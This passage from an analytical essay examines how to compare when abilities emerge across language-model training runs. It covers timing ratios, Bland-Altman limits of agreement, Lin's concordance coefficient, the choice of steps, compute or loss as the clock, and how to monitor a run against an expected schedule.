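The original figure of 19,000 steps is also odd. The first version counted a task as learned at 10% accuracy, but guessing between the two possible answers gives 50%. A model would therefore pass as soon as it learned to give one of those two answers, and it is hard to see why that would take so long. The delay may come from a fault in one run or in its scoring, but a reader who saw only the ρ of 0.78 would have had no reason to investigate it.

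### What to report beside ρ

The most useful way to detect large timing differences despite a high correlation is to calculate the ratio of the two models' emergence times on each task. Ratios are easiest to summarise on a logarithmic scale, where taking twice as long and taking half as long are equally far from no difference. The median ratio measures how much slower one model is on a typical task, and the standard deviation of the log ratios measures how much this varies from task to task.

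The slope from regressing one model's log times on the other's shows whether one model's learning times are more spread out. If the slope is 1, one model is slower by about the same factor on every task. If it is below 1, the model whose times are being predicted learned the tasks within a proportionally narrower range of times. The table compares the invented models above with Billa's smallest and largest models at the middle difficulty level, using the emergence times in the current version (own calculation).

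| | Invented models, B relative to A | Billa's models, smallest relative to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 0.95 |
| Median ratio of emergence times | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Lowest and highest ratio | 0.9 and 10 | 1.0 and 4.0 |
| Standard deviation of the log ratios, as a factor | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Slope of log times | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Largest rank shift | 0 places | 1 place |

Billa's two models have a lower ρ than the invented models but are far more alike in timing. The invented models' slope of 0.12 means that when A takes twice as long to learn one task as another, B typically takes only about 9% longer.

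Noise in the predictor's times flattens a regression line, so the slope depends on which model is the predictor. For Billa's models, the slope is 0.88 one way and 1.04 the other. If the choice of predictor made no difference, the second slope would be the inverse of the first, 1.14. Dividing the standard deviation of one model's log times by the other's avoids this problem and gives 0.92.

Checkpoints also limit how precise a ratio can be, especially for early tasks. The ratio of 4.0 in the table is for comparing two numbers, which the smallest model learned at step 400 and the largest at step 100. With tests every 100 steps, the largest model could have crossed the threshold at any point in the first 100, so the true ratio could be 3 or 30.

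Tasks that never emerged have no ratio. Liu and colleagues record them at 1,001 billion tokens when a run lasts a trillion. This works for ranks, because any number past the end of the run would give the same order, but it isn't an actual emergence time. If one model learned a task at 500 billion tokens and the other never did, the recorded ratio would be 2 and the true one might be 20 or infinite. It is better to report such a ratio as "at least 2" and leave it out of the standard deviation and the slope.

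For pairs of tasks that matter in practice, researchers should also report the lead time, which is how long after the first task the second one emerges. Billa's six models all learned sorting, addition and modular arithmetic in that order at the middle level, so every pair of models has a ρ of 1 on these three tasks, but the lead times differ considerably (own calculation from Billa's table).

| Model's parameters | Steps from sorting to addition | Steps from addition to modular arithmetic |
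|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 4,600 | 800 |
| 1.8 million | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| 7.4 million | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| 25 million | 2,500 | 400 |
| 85 million | 2,600 | 100 |
| 151 million | 2,100 | 900 |

All six models learned addition before modular arithmetic, but the gap between the two varied by a factor of 20. In two of the models, an evaluator who tested every 1,000 steps would have first detected both abilities in the same test. Sorting was a much more consistent predictor of when addition would appear, because addition took between 3.4 and 5.2 times as many steps as sorting in every model.

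### Correlation and agreement

The same problem arises in medicine when a laboratory replaces one instrument with another. The two need to give the same readings, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Two Methods of Clinical Measurement*, compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94, but for an individual patient one meter could easily read 75 or 80 litres a minute higher or lower than the other.

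Bland and Altman recommended plotting the difference between each patient's two readings against the mean of the two. They also recommended calculating limits of agreement, which lie about two standard deviations above and below the mean difference and should contain roughly 95% of the differences. If the differences grow with the size of the readings, they recommended taking logarithms of the readings first, so that the limits become ratios.

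Emergence times call for logarithms, since a difference of 500 steps is large at step 1,000 and trivial at step 50,000. For Billa's smallest and largest models, the mean log ratio is 0.676 and the standard deviation is 0.381, so the limits are

0.676 ± 1.96 × 0.381 = −0.07 and 1.42

Converted back to ratios, the limits are 0.93 and 4.1. On a similar task, the smallest model could take anywhere from about as many steps as the largest to about four times as many (own calculation). Without the number-comparison task, which the largest model learned too early to time accurately, the limits narrow to 1.0 and 3.0.

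Limits estimated from only eight tasks are imprecise. By Bland and Altman's approximate formula, the standard error of each limit is √(3/n) times the standard deviation, so the upper limit of 4.1 has a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 7.2 (own calculation). The plot is useful even with few tasks because it shows trends that the limits don't show. In the invented example, the ratio falls steadily from 10 to 0.9, so one pair of limits for all tasks would be misleading.

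Lin (1989), in *A Concordance Correlation Coefficient to Evaluate Reproducibility*, proposed a single number for agreement. In an ordinary correlation, the points can lie close to any rising straight line. Lin's coefficient is 1 only if they all lie on the line where both values are equal:

ρc = 2sxy / (sx² + sy² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here sxy is the covariance of the two sets of values, sx² and sy² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. The last term in the denominator lowers the coefficient when one model is slower overall. The coefficient is also lower when the variances differ, meaning that one model's times are more spread out.

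The log times of the invented models have an ordinary correlation of 0.999 but a Lin's coefficient of 0.11. For Billa's two models, the values are 0.95 and 0.81 (own calculation).

Like other correlations, Lin's coefficient rises when the tasks cover a wider range of times. Adding a very easy task and a very hard one usually raises it, even though the models agree no better on the other tasks. Limits of agreement don't have this problem, and they give ratios that a developer can use. They seem the better choice for learning times, with Lin's coefficient as a supplement for readers who want one number.

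### Which clock

The comparisons so far have measured timing in steps or tokens. They could also use compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, or loss, the model's average error when it predicts text. The choice doesn't affect ρ as long as the measure only rises (or, for loss, only falls) during each model's training, but it can greatly change the timing ratios.

If the batch size is fixed, steps and tokens differ only by a constant factor. For an ordinary transformer, compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so within any one model it also differs from tokens by a constant factor. Switching between these measures of training time therefore multiplies every ratio of two models' learning times by the same number. This changes the median ratio but not the spread of the log ratios or the slope.

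The median learning time can change greatly when it is measured in compute instead of steps. Billa's largest model learns a typical task in about half as many steps as the smallest, but it has about 370 times as many parameters, so it needs about 190 times as much compute (own calculation). Steps are the right measure of how much training data a model needs, and compute is closer to what the training costs.

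Loss measures how far a model has progressed rather than how much went into training it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued for aligning models by loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted performance against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve. Another 28 smaller models, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely followed the same pattern.

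If ability depended on loss alone, every model would pass the threshold for a given task at the same loss. Since loss falls during training, every model would also learn the tasks in the same order. Apart from noise, ρ would be 1, and so would every timing ratio measured in loss.

Even then, the loss clock might not separate the abilities of most interest. On four of the harder benchmarks, which cover exam questions and math word problems, all three of Du and colleagues' models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The order of these four benchmarks on the clock would therefore depend on small measurement errors.

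Du and colleagues also point out that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text or with different tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. They suggest testing all models on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size. Another common solution is to measure error per byte of text instead of per token.

Later studies support the loss clock mainly for models trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that when Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a different kind of network, reached similar losses on the same training data, they also had similar losses on many other tests. Changing the training data changed the relation between training loss and test loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of different sizes, trained with several methods for stretching limited data, fell on a single curve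 of performance against error per byte. However, that curve shows averages over groups of benchmarks, while a learning order depends on individual tasks.

However, *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that publicly available models with the same average loss can perform differently on the same tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. Some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks, and in a few cases the model with the lower loss did worse. This paper studied plasticity, which is how well a model adapts to further training, so it is weaker evidence about abilities tested directly at each checkpoint.

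Loss is therefore a good measure of when tasks are learned for comparing seeds or sizes of one model family, but a doubtful one for comparing families with different data, such as the four that Liu and colleagues studied. A useful test would be to record each model's error per byte on a common text when it learns each of their 91 tasks. If the timing ratios moved closer to 1, much of the difference in timing would come from how fast the models improve in general.

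In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own measurements. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to estimate that the loss of successive models on a fixed set of code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A safety plan that assumes a fixed number of months between the appearance of two abilities could therefore be badly wrong, even if each ability keeps appearing at the same loss.

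In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. He also notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The loss therefore can't be used to date an ability that a model acquires only at that stage.

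### Monitoring a training run

Liu and colleagues propose using their tasks to check whether a model is "ahead of or behind schedule". That check requires expected times, but the regularity they found is in the order. The order alone can show that a model has skipped a task, but not that the whole run is late.

To build a schedule, a developer needs earlier runs and a measure of how much their times vary. Suppose a developer trains a seventh model like Billa's six, and it learns sorting at step 800. The earlier models took 3.4 to 5.2 times as many steps to learn addition as sorting, so the developer would expect the new model to learn addition between about step 2,800 and step 4,200. If it still couldn't add at step 5,000, it would be learning addition later, relative to sorting, than any of the earlier six.

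But a task can also be late by chance. If the seventh model is no different in kind from the other six, it has a one in seven chance of being the slowest on a given task. With 91 tasks, a healthy run would be the slowest on 13 of them on average. A developer who uses this rule needs 19 earlier runs to lower the chance of a false alarm to 5% per task (own calculation). Few developers have that many comparable runs of a large model, so most would have to rely on smaller models and assume that the timing carries over, or raise an alarm only when many tasks are late at once.

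Using two clocks would make the alarms more informative. If a model learns most tasks late when measured in tokens but on time when measured in loss, the whole run is learning slowly, and the developer might check the training settings. If it learns most tasks on time but translation late by both clocks, the problem is more likely to be in the translation data. Either diagnosis needs closely spaced checkpoints, and Liu and colleagues' were too far apart to detect a delay of 10 billion tokens.
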